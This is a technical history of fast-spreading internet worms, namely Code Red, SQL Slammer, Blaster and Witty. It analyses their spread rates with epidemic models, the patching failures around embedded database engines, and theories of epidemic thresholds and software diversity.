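Code Red took most of a day to spread, which gave people some time to react. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that later worms would spread too quickly for that. They tested a simulator on a worm making 10 scans a second among 300,000 vulnerable machines, and its output matched a logistic curve with a K of 2.6, close to the 2.5 given by the formula. A simulated worm that scanned ten times as fast reached nearly all the machines in under an hour. Adding a more efficient search and a faster start cut the time to about 15 minutes. They called this a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame.

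The simulation assumed that every machine could reach every other and that the network could carry all the traffic, so it left out the congestion that Zou and colleagues described in the same year. But even a worm several times slower than the simulated one would have spread faster than people could respond. At the patching rate of late July 2001, owners would have protected only another 0.06% of machines in an hour. SQL Slammer tested the forecast in January 2003.

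## 2003: SQL Slammer and the database engine hidden in other products

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database server, SQL Server 2000, and infected at least 75,000 machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. The 2002 forecast of 15 minutes assumed a head start and a more efficient search. Slammer had neither and tried addresses at random. Many owners of the flawed software did not know they had it, because it came inside other products.

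### One packet and no reply

SQL Server 2000 let administrators run several database servers, called instances, on one machine. Each instance used its own port, a numbered channel for network traffic. The SQL Server Resolution Service, on port 1434, told connecting programs which port to use. David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software discovered that certain requests to this service could overflow a buffer. Microsoft (2002) disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 24 July 2002 in security bulletin MS02-039.

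The service took requests by UDP, a protocol that lets a sender transmit data without first setting up a connection. Code Red had attacked web servers, which use TCP, so each of its threads had to wait for a reply to an opening packet before sending the exploit, and most addresses never replied. The whole Slammer worm, including its exploit, fit in one UDP packet of 404 bytes, 28 of which were addressing information.

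When the packet reached a vulnerable server, the overflow started the worm's code. The code looked up the Windows functions it needed, prepared a packet with a copy of itself, and seeded its random number generator from the machine's clock. It then looped endlessly, calculating an address and sending the packet there without checking whether it arrived.

Only the speed of the machine's connection limited this loop. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues calculate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that a machine able to upload one megabit a second could try 280 addresses a second, and one able to upload 100 megabits a second could try 28,000. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed tried 26,000 addresses a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

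| | Code Red, July 2001 | SQL Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the worm | about 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes |
| What limited its scanning | waiting for replies | bandwidth |
| Tries per infected host | about 6 a second | about 4,000 a second |
| Infected hosts | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Growth rate K, from fitted curves | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour | 6.7 a minute |
| Doubling time, ln 2 / K | 23 to 26 minutes | 6 seconds |

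UDP made it easy for Slammer to send packets quickly, but it was not essential. Weaver and colleagues point out that a small TCP worm could also send its opening packets at full speed and handle the replies in a separate thread. This takes more skill to program because the worm's author has to build the packets by hand.

### Checking the published figures

Moore and colleagues reported that Slammer's doubling time in the first minute was 8.5 seconds, give or take one. That figure is probably 1/K, where K is the initial growth rate, rather than the actual doubling time, and the same is probably true of their 37 minutes for Code Red. The curve they fitted to firewall records in *Inside the Slammer Worm* has a K of 6.7 per minute, which gives a doubling time of 6.2 seconds.

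The formula K = rN/2^32 predicts a slower spread. With 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts, K is 4.2 a minute and the doubling time is 9.9 seconds. To reach a K of 6.7 a minute, the worm would have needed 120,000 vulnerable hosts or an average of 6,400 scans a second. Even a doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable hosts at 4,000 scans a second. The average scan rate is only approximate, so these calculations don't measure the number of vulnerable hosts, but they suggest that 75,000 is too low.

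The logistic curve fits only about the first 40 seconds. After that, infected machines were competing for the same network links, so each new one added less traffic than the last. The total levelled off after about three minutes at just over 55 million scans, or roughly 180 gigabits of traffic, a second. If 75,000 machines had each kept up 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million, so congestion must have cut the average to about 730 or less per machine.

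Once the total number of scans per second, S, stops growing, the infected share i follows a different equation:

di/dt = (S / 2^32) (1 − i)

The logistic equation's factor i is missing because another infected host no longer adds any scans. At 55 million scans a second, each clean host has a 1.3% chance per second of being hit, however many others are infected. At that rate, the worm would find 90% of the remaining clean hosts in three minutes, or six minutes in total including the three minutes of growth. Moore and colleagues estimate that covering 90% of the internet at the peak rate would take a little more than ten minutes, which is probably more realistic because saturated links also dropped packets bound for clean hosts.

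The 90% figure is therefore an estimate from the scan rate. Nobody had counted the vulnerable hosts beforehand or could count the infected ones afterwards.

Slammer's speed also mattered for less popular software. Moore and colleagues explain that attackers used to consider populations of 20,000 machines or fewer too small for a scanning worm, because so few tries would succeed. At Code Red's six tries a second, a worm starting from one host needs about four days to infect half of a population of 20,000, which gives users time to react. At 4,000 tries a second, it infects half in nine minutes and 99% in 13.

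### Why nobody could count the victims

Slammer chose its addresses with a common type of random number generator. It multiplies the last number x by a constant, adds another constant b, and keeps the lowest 32 bits:

x' = (214013 x + b) mod 2^32

With the usual b of 2,531,011, the sequence runs through all 4.3 billion possible addresses before it repeats. Slammer's author apparently tried to write the negative of this number, was off by one, and then added it instead of subtracting it. The resulting b was even, which breaks the sequence into many separate loops. The author also failed to clear a processor register, and its old contents altered b in a way that depended on the version of a SQL Server file. Each copy of the worm tried only the addresses in the loop where it started.

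This hardly slowed the outbreak. Different copies had different seeds, and a copy's chance of starting in a given loop was proportional to the loop's length. Together, the copies therefore covered the internet evenly, and Moore and colleagues could estimate the total scan rate from a small sample of addresses.

Moore and colleagues could not count infected machines in the same way. They were effectively monitoring one address in 16,384. A copy making 4,000 properly random tries a second would have hit a monitored address every four seconds on average, so few infected machines could have gone undetected for half an hour. But many copies were in loops that contained no monitored addresses, so those copies never appeared in the data. The 74,856 addresses they recorded in the first 30 minutes are therefore a minimum. They call the real number "undoubtedly larger", which agrees with the calculation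 from K.

### The response came too late

Many sites had begun to block traffic to port 1434 within an hour. According to Weaver and colleagues, the substantial response came two or three hours after the release, when it was still Friday night in the United States. By then the worm had infected almost every host it could, so the filters stopped the flood of traffic but saved very few machines.

Slammer was also unusually easy to filter because every copy looked the same and hardly anyone needed port 1434 across the open internet. If the worm had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm itself.

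Human response was far from effective. An infected host that caused 6.7 new infections a minute and kept scanning for two hours would infect about 800 others if nearly all hosts stayed vulnerable, a reproduction number of about 800. To get below the epidemic threshold, owners would have needed to patch 99.9% of the vulnerable machines in advance or disconnect each infected machine within nine seconds on average.

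Slammer also persisted for months. *FrankenPatch* (Berinato, 2003), a report for the business magazine *CIO*, describes how internet providers agreed on the Monday after the outbreak to block port 1434. When they reopened it ten days later, infections rose sharply. In mid-July, Slammer was still the worm that the monitoring service Wormwatch recorded most often.

### The database engine inside other products

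Slammer also infected machines whose owners had never bought SQL Server. Microsoft had a free version, the Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine (MSDE), which was based on the same code and had the same flaw. MSDE did not need a database administrator. A program that stored records, such as a backup system or an antivirus console, could install MSDE as part of its own setup and use it in the background.

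Microsoft shipped MSDE with several of its own products, including its programming package Visual Studio. The company's web server management package installed MSDE by default, according to Microsoft's *Application Center 2000 and the Slammer Worm*. Microsoft also supplied other software makers with "merge modules", components that let them build MSDE into their own installation programs. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure told Berinato that about 130 products from other makers contained MSDE, and that many administrators would not know it was there.

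On the day after the outbreak, Smith (2003) forwarded a news report about MSDE to a security mailing list and asked how to tell whether a Windows machine had it. Microsoft (2002) answered this question in a later version of its bulletin MS02-061, advising users to search the disk for sqlservr.exe and check the file's version number. A company with thousands of desktops would have had to repeat this on every one. In February, the administrators of one small network found hundreds of copies and did not know how they had got there.

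### Lists of affected products

Customers had to rely on product lists that volunteers compiled in the days after the outbreak. In *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products*, Wysopal (2003) named twelve products from makers whose warnings he had not seen. They included server management tools from Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and the backup program Veritas Backup Exec. Five were antivirus or security products from McAfee, Trend Micro and Internet Security Systems. He had collected the names from a government bulletin and discussion lists, and thought there were "likely many more". Half an hour later he added that Veritas had warned its Backup Exec customers on the day of the outbreak. He also pointed readers to a longer list on SQLSecurity.com.

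Another list, on the security site GRC, included Microsoft's computer game Age of Mythology and PatchLink, a product for installing patches.

Even the makers were not always sure which of their products were vulnerable. On 26 January, Cisco (2003) listed five affected products, including the office telephone system CallManager and the voicemail system Unity. The next day, Cisco removed two of the five as not vulnerable and added MSDE to the advisory, which had mentioned only SQL Server. A week later, it cleared version 5.0 of a third product, a manager for broadband services, because only version 5.1 was affected.

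Even if these lists had been complete, they would not have shown how many hosts Slammer could infect. A product could contain the older MSDE 1.0, based on SQL Server 7.0, which did not have the flaw. Some products installed MSDE only under certain options. Williams (2003) quotes a user of McAfee's and Websense's products who wrote that they "may install" MSDE, usually in the default installation. CERT (2003) adds that not every application using MSDE listened to the network by default, and Slammer could not infect a copy that was not listening on port 1434. Lister (2003) scanned most of the network at his workplace and reported that a great many applications installed MSDE but only a minority listened on that port.

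Firewalls reduced the number further. Weaver and colleagues note that many copies of Slammer could never scan their own local network because of faults in its random number generator. Most machines infected in the first few minutes must therefore have been directly reachable from the internet. Microsoft had advised in July 2002 that only sites offering several instances of SQL Server to the internet needed to leave port 1434 open.

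This explains how MSDE could be so common and the victims so few. It is unclear how common MSDE was. In the August 2003 version of *Patch and Pray*, Berinato (2003) writes that Cooper found MSDE "in half of TruSecure's clients", which could mean half of the company's customers. The November version instead gives an estimate that half of all corporate desktop machines had it. The August wording is safer because a company with one copy among thousands of machines could still count as a client with MSDE.

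For the models, N is the number of copies of the flawed component that the worm can reach and infect. If a product j has s copies in use, a share a of them contain the vulnerable engine, a share l are listening and reachable, and owners have patched a share p, then

N = Σ s_j a_j l_j (1 − p_j)

summed over all the products that contain the component. Sales figures give at best s. The other three depend on versions, installation options, firewalls and maintenance, and nobody collects them for a component that the owners don't know about. The most direct way to find the hosts is to search as the worm does, by sending a harmless request to every address and seeing which ones answer.

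A defender who counts only the products bought can also greatly overestimate how many hosts are protected. Suppose an organisation has 50 database servers and 200 listening copies of MSDE inside other products. It patches all 50 servers and believes it has protected everything, but only 20% of its vulnerable hosts have the patch. Something like this happened at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. According to Berinato, its SQL Servers had the patch, and Slammer got in through MSDE.

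The hidden engine also made the population more uniform than it appeared. McAfee's antivirus console and Trend Micro's cleanup server were competing products, yet both were on Wysopal's list because they contained the same engine. Buying from different makers does not protect against a flaw in a component their products share. This problem returned in 2021 with Log4j, a logging component embedded in many Java programs.

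### Why a six-month-old patch was missing

Microsoft had released a patch 185 days before Slammer appeared, but anyone who had only MSDE could easily overlook the notices about it. *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, as forwarded to a security mailing list on the day of publication (Ahmad, 2002), named only SQL Server 2000 as the affected software. Microsoft added MSDE a day later. The bulletin's severity table rated the buffer overflows critical for servers and "None" for client systems, although MSDE ran on many desktops.

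Installing the patch was laborious because administrators had to copy files into place by hand and, according to Berinato, change settings and permissions. Microsoft released three more security patches for SQL Server by mid-October 2002. The last of these, MS02-061, included the fix for the flaw that Slammer used, but it interfered with SQL Server's normal operation in some circumstances. On 30 October Microsoft published an additional repair, numbered 317748.

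The repair could undo the security patch because its package contained an old, vulnerable version of the file that the patch had replaced. Anyone who installed the repair after the patch saw a dialog box asking whether to overwrite existing files, and had to answer "No" to stay protected. An administrator who had installed every update could therefore still have a vulnerable server.

Microsoft's checking tools might not have revealed the missing patch. Coombs (2003), in *A response to Bruce Schneier on MS patch management and Sapphire*, writes that the company's two programs for finding missing patches failed to report the SQL Server flaw during 2002 because Microsoft had not kept their data file up to date. Microsoft corrected the file a couple of weeks before the outbreak, but by then it was steering users towards the tool that did not check for SQL Server patches by default. Windows Update,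 the automatic service for Windows, did not supply SQL Server patches either. This is one practitioner's account, though he describes the settings and file versions in enough detail for others to check.

Many organisations also delayed patching on purpose. A CERT expert told Berinato that some financial institutions required six weeks of testing before they installed a patch. Frank Clark, then head of information technology at Covenant Health, a group of six hospitals, preferred to wait for a service pack, a set of fixes that the maker had certified together. Microsoft released Service Pack 3 only days before Slammer. Some customers who installed it in a hurry found that Best Software's MAS 500, their accounting software, no longer ran.

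Embedded copies were also harder to update. To apply Service Pack 3 to a copy of MSDE that came with the programming tool Visual FoxPro, the owner had to identify the file that had installed it, according to a Microsoft support article. Application Center needed its own version of an earlier service pack before it could take the security patch.

Slammer also infected a number of Microsoft's own machines. A company spokesman admitted that they had not been patched and that full compliance was a struggle. On 26 January, the day after the outbreak, Microsoft reissued MS02-061 with an installer and the October repair included. It later released a new edition of MSDE that contained the Slammer fixes and, according to Microsoft's description, no longer came with the merge modules.

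Berinato concludes that better patching could not have stopped Slammer. The arithmetic supports this for the outbreak as a whole, because under these conditions owners had no realistic prospect of patching 99.9% of all copies, including the ones they did not know about. But the conclusion is too strong for any one owner, since a correctly patched machine was immune.

### Damage to machines without the flaw

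Most of Slammer's damage came from its traffic; the worm did not delete or steal anything. One infected machine on a fast local network could send far more data than the site's internet connection could carry, which cut off every other computer there, whatever software it ran. The worm also sent traffic to so many different addresses that some routers and switches ran out of memory or processing capacity. At Berkeley, staff had to reset several switches after removing the infected machines. At Covenant Health, the whole network went down and doctors returned to paper records.

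The best-known failures were of Bank of America's cash machines and of the dispatchers' data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues mention both but rely on press reports, so the technical cause of each is uncertain.

The infection at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio is better documented. In August 2003, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent a formal notice about the worm to the operators of all the country's nuclear reactors (NRC (2003)). According to its press release a few days later (NRC), the infection had increased data traffic on the plant's network in January. OODA Loop (2003) reported that the plant's operator traced the infection to an unprotected connection that a contractor had set up to the corporate network. The operator had also not installed Microsoft's patch.

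The plant's process computer and a display of safety readings went offline for several hours. The display was unavailable for nearly five hours, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), a repost of a SecurityFocus news report. An analogue backup kept working. Operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but the commission did not formally class them as safety equipment, a spokesman told CBS News. The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. The commission found that the worm had not compromised safety.

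## 2003 and 2004: Blaster and Witty, a very large and a very small population

In August 2003, the Blaster worm exploited a flaw in a service that ran on nearly every Windows 2000 and Windows XP machine. Worldwide counts of infected machines range from about 100,000 to 16 million. In March 2004, the Witty worm attacked a much smaller population, the machines running one version of one company's security software. It infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes.

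### Blaster: 26 days from patch to worm

Windows machines use a service called Remote Procedure Call (RPC) to send one another requests to run programs. One kind of request contained a machine name, and an overlong name overflowed a buffer. Microsoft published a patch on 16 July 2003 and withheld the details of the flaw to delay attackers, but this gained little time. A researcher writing for Errata Security (2013) recalls that his team worked out the details in an hour and had a rough exploit about three hours later.

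An exploit was public by 26 July. Blaster's author copied it into the worm, which appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update*, other attackers had already been exploiting the flaw with widespread tools for more than two weeks, and some of these tools left back doors that would remain after Blaster was removed.

Most owners had not patched their systems in the 26 days either. Dan Ingevaldson of Internet Security Systems, whose products Witty later attacked, told Datamation that the company's tests over the previous few days had found about 70% of systems still unpatched.

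### Guessing the version of Windows

Each copy of Blaster picked a starting address, which was in its own block of 65,536 addresses 40% of the time and anywhere on the internet otherwise. It then tried addresses in order from that point, twenty at a time. A successful exploit opened a back door, which the attacking machine used to make the victim fetch the worm's file.

Blaster's exploit needed a memory address that differed between Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but the worm did not check which version a target ran. Each time a copy started, it selected the XP address with a probability of 80% and the Windows 2000 address otherwise, and used it on every target. The wrong address did not infect the target but probably crashed its RPC service, because the overflow still overwrote memory. On Windows XP, that crash made the machine restart after about a minute.

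If a share x of the vulnerable hosts runs XP, the guessing changes the formula for random scanning to

K = (0.8x + 0.2(1 − x)) × rN / 2^32

With an even mix of the two versions, the worm grows half as fast as one that always guesses right. But hosts running either version remain vulnerable, because a machine that survives a wrong guess can still be infected by the next copy. A worm author interested only in speed would have attacked the more common version every time, which would have left all machines running the other version uninfected.

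Even with the guessing, Blaster doubled about every nine minutes in its first hours, according to University of Michigan measurements. This gives a K of 4.6 an hour. Its activity began to fall within eight hours and then halved roughly every 12 hours. If the decline came from cleaning, R0 was at most about 80, so halving K again would have left the worm far above the epidemic threshold.

A different kind of variation prevented infection entirely. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, but Microsoft had built it with a compiler option that detected the overflow and shut the service down, so Blaster could crash these machines but not take them over.

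### How many machines Blaster infected

*Flow-Level Traffic Analysis of the Blaster and Sobig Worm Outbreaks* (Dübendorfer, Wagner and colleagues, 2005) reports the smallest count, only 215 successful infections in just over four days. The count comes from the traffic records of a Swiss academic network that carried about 5% of the country's internet traffic. The records covered only traffic crossing the network's border, but Blaster preferred nearby targets and needed several separate connections to complete an infection. The ten most successful attacking machines caused 138 of the 215 infections, so a single K for every host would describe this outbreak poorly.

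The Michigan researchers monitored an unused block containing one in 256 of all internet addresses and saw 106,000 different sources in 24 hours. A monitor of this size soon detects almost any host that scans at random. But Blaster scanned addresses in order, so a host became visible only if its scan started inside the block or eventually reached it. If the starting addresses had been evenly spread, only about one scan in 430 would have started inside. They probably were not, because the worm seeded its random numbers badly, so nobody can scale the 106,000 up to a total, and it is best read as a minimum.

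DShield, a service that collects logs from tens of thousands of firewalls and other security devices, recorded 208,000 sources, compared with 7,000 before the outbreak. Together, DShield and the Michigan monitor recorded no infection attempts from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet. CERT estimated hundreds of thousands of victims. Its incident team leader, Marty Lindner, said in eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move* that the worm had trouble spreading beyond local networks, which made infected machines harder to count.

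Microsoft's numbers are far higher because it could check machines directly. In January 2004 it released a removal tool and offered it through Windows Update. TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs* reports that the service then found more than 16 million infected systems, about 8 million of which installed the patch and used the tool. This method also reached machines behind firewalls, but it covered several months, and the tool removed several variants of the worm. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Provides Blaster Removal Tool* (2004), some home users had installed the patch without removing the worm, so some of the detected machines were no longer vulnerable.

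Blaster therefore seems more likely to have infected several million machines over its lifetime than a few hundred thousand, though not all at once. The Michigan researchers concluded that Microsoft's cleanup tool had little effect, because the scanning they observed hardly changed in January. But their monitor may just as well have missed most of the machines that the tool cleaned.

In August and September 2004, researchers still saw more than 200,000 addresses infected with Blaster, spread across about 90,000 blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses. Of these blocks, 73% had not appeared in the original outbreak. Some of this change may come from machines changing addresses, but the worm also seems to have infected new machines as owners cleaned or retired the old ones. The models do not allow for this because they treat N, the number of machines that can be infected, as fixed. Microsoft's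 second service pack for Windows XP turned on a firewall by default, which takes a machine out of N even if the flaw remains. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day, but found few on machines with this service pack.

### The damage, and a worm meant to help

Blaster did its damage by making computers restart and by generating network traffic. Lindner said that some home users could not get enough bandwidth to download the patch. In Sweden, the infection clogged 40 servers of the provider TeliaSonera and affected about 20,000 customers, according to eWeek's *Computer Infection Snarls Global Networks*. A survey of 19 research universities found that they spent an average of almost $300,000 each over five weeks to recover from Blaster and its variants. The worm's planned attack on Microsoft's update service failed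 because it targeted an address that only redirected visitors to the real site.

On 18 August somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered machines through the same flaw and tried to remove Blaster and install the patch. Blaster had peaked a week earlier, so Welchia came too late to prevent the outbreak. Its scanning added to Blaster's traffic, and it caused considerable damage of its own. The number of hosts scanning Blaster's port rose again when Welchia appeared. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004, so the scanning continued for months.

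### Witty: a flaw in the firewall

Internet Security Systems (ISS) sold firewalls and intrusion detectors under names such as BlackICE and RealSecure. According to the company's alert, *Vulnerability in ICQ Parsing in ISS Products* (2004), all its current products for protecting hosts, servers and networks shared one module for inspecting traffic. The part of this module that read messages from the chat program ICQ contained several buffer overflows.

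The module treated any UDP packet from port 4000 as an ICQ message, even if no program on the machine was listening for it. As with Slammer, one packet could therefore take over a machine. eEye, the company that had published Code Red's flaw, found this one too. In its advisory, *Internet Security Systems PAM ICQ Server Response Processing Vulnerability* (posted by Maiffret, 2004), eEye warned that a single packet to a network's broadcast address could compromise every vulnerable machine on that network at once.

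The shared module made the company's products a single population, and the advisory listed 13 product versions. But Witty could infect only machines with version 3.6.16 of the module, which limited it to a smaller part of that population. Weaver and Ellis (2004) note in *Analyzing the Attacker* that the worm might have crashed older versions.

### One day's notice

Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, recorded the worm's first packet at 8:45 p.m. Pacific time on 19 March, the day after eEye and ISS disclosed the flaw. They call this the shortest known interval between a disclosure and a worm. Weaver and Ellis put the interval at less than 48 hours, and Schneier, in *The Witty Worm*, at about 36. Maiffret's message is timestamped 3:57 p.m. on 18 March, so the interval was just under 29 hours unless eEye had published the advisory elsewhere earlier.

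A vulnerability note by Manion and Rafail (2004) gives 8 March as the date the flaw became public, but that is the day eEye reported it to ISS. According to Weaver and Ellis, ISS released a corrected version on 9 March. BlackICE owners could have installed it ten days before the worm appeared, but the release notes did not mention a security fix.

### The first ten seconds

Witty infected 110 hosts in its first ten seconds and 160 in its first thirty. Shannon and Moore calculate that a single copy scanning at random had less than one chance in 10^607 of doing this. The attacker must have started either with a list of vulnerable machines or with machines already under his control.

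Weaver and Ellis favoured the second explanation because a vulnerable machine gave no sign of the flaw unless somebody exploited it, and nobody had reported scanning before the outbreak. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver later reached the opposite conclusion in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005). They reconstructed the worm's random numbers from its packets and used them to trace what individual machines had done. The 110 machines were all at one US military site and ran the ordinary worm. Another machine, at a European internet provider, ran different code and had probably launched the worm at a prepared list of targets.

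This is stronger evidence than the earlier argument because it concerns what the machines were running. Kumar and colleagues also speculate that the attacker was an ISS insider who knew which customers had the software.

### How a small population fell in 45 minutes

At the height of the Witty outbreak, an infected host tried 970 addresses a second on average. With 12,000 vulnerable hosts, the growth rate K is 0.16 a minute and the doubling time is just over four minutes. Witty had a thirtieth of Code Red's vulnerable hosts, but each host scanned about 160 times as fast, so Witty's growth rate was more than five times as high.

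The prepared list saved about half an hour. In the model, the worm infects half its population in 26 minutes when it starts from 160 hosts and in 58 minutes when it starts from one. Weaver and Ellis estimate that Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours without the list. Shannon and Moore saw the number of active hosts level off after about 45 minutes. Kumar and colleagues' figure of 75 minutes is the length of the recordings they analyzed.

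Kumar and colleagues found a subtle bug in Witty, which Schneier had earlier described as bug-free and as having infected the entire vulnerable population. Because of the way Witty combined its random numbers, it never tried about 10% of all addresses, and it tried another 10% twice as often as the rest. After 1,000 seconds, it had infected about a third of its eventual victims at addresses scanned at the normal rate and half of those at addresses scanned at double the rate. This is close to what the model predicts. If two thirds of the hosts escape at the normal rate, (2/3)^2, or 44%, should escape at double the rate, leaving 56% infected.

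Shannon and Moore give 12,000 as the most hosts Witty could have infected, because some machines appeared under several addresses. In *Witty once more*, written for the antivirus company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) argued that this number was too low because many machines had corrupted themselves before anyone could see them, and other firewalls had hidden more. The first reason is weak, because each copy sent 20,000 packets before it first tried to write to a disk, and on average about 78 of these would have gone to the addresses that Shannon and Moore monitored. Firewalls could well have hidden some infections inside companies.

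After every 20,000 packets, Witty picked one of eight possible disk numbers and, if that disk existed, overwrote a random 64-kilobyte block. At 970 packets a second, a machine with one disk would have lost only about a megabyte in 45 minutes. Most machines therefore stayed up long enough to spread the worm, though the damage eventually crashed many of them. Half the infected hosts were inactive after twelve hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the disk damage.

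### Is rarely used software safe from worms?

| | Blaster | Witty |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable software | RPC service in Windows 2000 and XP | one version of a module in ISS products |
| Public disclosure to worm | 26 days | about 29 hours |
| Hosts infected | at least 106,000, probably millions | about 12,000 |
| Early doubling time | about 9 minutes | about 4 minutes, calculated |
| Activity peaked after | less than 8 hours | about 45 minutes |

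Witty showed that a worm can spread quickly among few hosts if it scans fast enough. Schneier notes that earlier worms in small populations, such as Scalper and Slapper, were very slow. Before Witty, users of uncommon software had reason to feel safe, both because a worm would spread slowly among so few hosts and because attackers would prefer a larger target. Moore told SDSC, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, that even rarely deployed software could now lead to break-ins on a wide scale.

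Willison, in *It's only going to get worse*, went further, expecting that a similar worm could infect almost every machine running even BeOS, a very rare operating system. Such a worm would need a flaw as easy to exploit as the one in ISS's module, which left any machine running the software vulnerable to a single packet. It would also need fast connections. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about half of Witty's hosts had links of 100 megabits a second, which would be unusual for home computers.

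Witty provides less evidence about the second reason. Its author seems to have chosen ISS or one of its customers deliberately, and one targeted attack is not enough to estimate how often attackers will bother with small populations.

An even smaller population would have given some protection against a worm like Witty. Suppose the 12,000 owners had been divided equally among twelve unrelated firewalls. A worm for one firewall could have infected at most 1,000 machines, and at Witty's scan rate would have needed eight and a half hours to spread from one host to half of those machines. If hosts dropped out as quickly as Witty's did, R0 would still have been about 14, so the outbreak would not have died out by itself. But owners and internet providers would have had most of a working day to respond.

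## Epidemic thresholds and software diversity: theory from 1991 to the 2010s

Software diversity can bring an outbreak below the epidemic threshold, because a worm or virus wastes attempts on machines that run other software. The amount of diversity needed depends on which machines an infected machine can reach. Researchers first studied this for viruses that people spread by sharing diskettes. The same formulas show that far more diversity is needed against a worm that scans the whole internet.

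### Why most viruses stayed rare

Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, credit Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM with the first complete mathematical model of computer virus spread, published in 1991. Most models of disease assumed random contact, but computer users mostly exchanged programs within small groups, and software dealers gave out far more disks than they took in. Kephart and White therefore represented the machines as a directed graph, in which arrows run from each machine to the machines that receive software from it.

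Suppose an infected machine infects each machine its arrows point to at a rate b, and its owner cleans it at a rate c, after which it can be infected again. If a typical machine has d outgoing arrows, the growth rate K is bd, and the virus can spread only if bd is greater than c. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, show two simulations with 100 machines. In the first, the virus spread five times as fast as owners removed it, and the number of infected machines rose to a plateau. The formula 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is bd/c, puts that plateau at 80 machines. In the second, the virus spread 10% more slowly than owners removed it, and it reached a few machines and disappeared.

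The fewer connections a network has, the more slowly a virus spreads and the more likely it is to die out. It also spreads more slowly if people who exchange disks with the same person tend to exchange them with each other, because many copies then reach machines that are already infected. White and colleagues found that worldwide growth in that case could be roughly linear instead of exponential.

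IBM could compare the model with records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. By 1995 there were thousands of viruses for DOS, then the PC operating system, but fewer than 10% of them had ever caused an incident on these PCs. Ten viruses caused more than two thirds of the incidents in the last year of the data. According to Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), part of the explanation is that many viruses were below the threshold.

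Few viruses spread far inside the companies either. Kephart and White report in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that an average incident infected 3.4 PCs while the companies were introducing antivirus software and central reporting, and 1.6 PCs in 1991, when these measures had been in place for some time. Below the threshold, an outbreak that starts on one machine infects 1/(1 − R0) machines on average, so these averages imply an R0 of about 0.7 at first and 0.4 later. Both values are probably too low, because the averages include incidents in which somebody found an infected diskette before it infected any PC.

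Central reporting helped because one discovery could lead to others. In Kephart and White's 1993 model, when somebody finds an infected machine, its neighbours are checked too. This "kill signal", as they called it, raises the cleaning rate where the virus is most likely to be.

Changes in hardware and software also moved viruses across the threshold. The Stoned virus could pass only to diskettes in a PC's A: drive, and it had started on 5.25-inch diskettes. As more new PCs came with a 3.5-inch A: drive, Stoned had fewer machines to spread between. It went from the most common virus in the world to a fairly rare one. The Jerusalem virus, which infected program files, declined because its cleaning rate rose. Windows often could not start with such a virus in memory, so users had to remove it even if they did not know what was wrong. Most viruses that infected a disk's boot sector left Windows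 working, and by spring 1995 they caused nearly 90% of incidents. White and colleagues had predicted this shift in 1994. They ruled out antivirus software as the cause because even old versions detected all the common viruses of both kinds.

A single cleanup does not have this effect. In early March 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March, and many people checked their PCs. They found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. Incidents fell for a few months and then rose again, as the model predicts if b and c return to their old values.

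### Networks with a few very well-connected machines

In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani pointed out a problem with this explanation in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They analyzed the survival of 814 viruses in reports to the magazine *Virus Bulletin* from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the rest lasted a long time. For example, the number of surviving boot viruses took about 14 months to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7), although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. The survivors also stayed rare. In the standard model, a virus that settles at 0.1% of machines must have an R0 of 1.001, and so many viruses are unlikely to have been just above the threshold by chance.

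Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested that the network was the reason. In a scale-free network, the share of machines with k contacts is proportional to k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. Most machines have few contacts, but a few hubs have an enormous number. An infection that follows a random link is k times as likely to arrive at a machine with k contacts as at a machine with one, and it can then leave by k links. Write λ for b/c, the infection rate per link divided by the cleaning rate. Near the start of an outbreak, the virus grows if

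λ ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ > 1

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square.

Suppose that 99 machines in 100 have three contacts and the hundredth has 300. The average number of contacts is about six, but ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is 152. If every machine had exactly six contacts, the ratio would be 6, so the hubs lower the threshold 25-fold. In an infinitely large scale-free network, ⟨k²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero, so a virus can persist however slowly it spreads.

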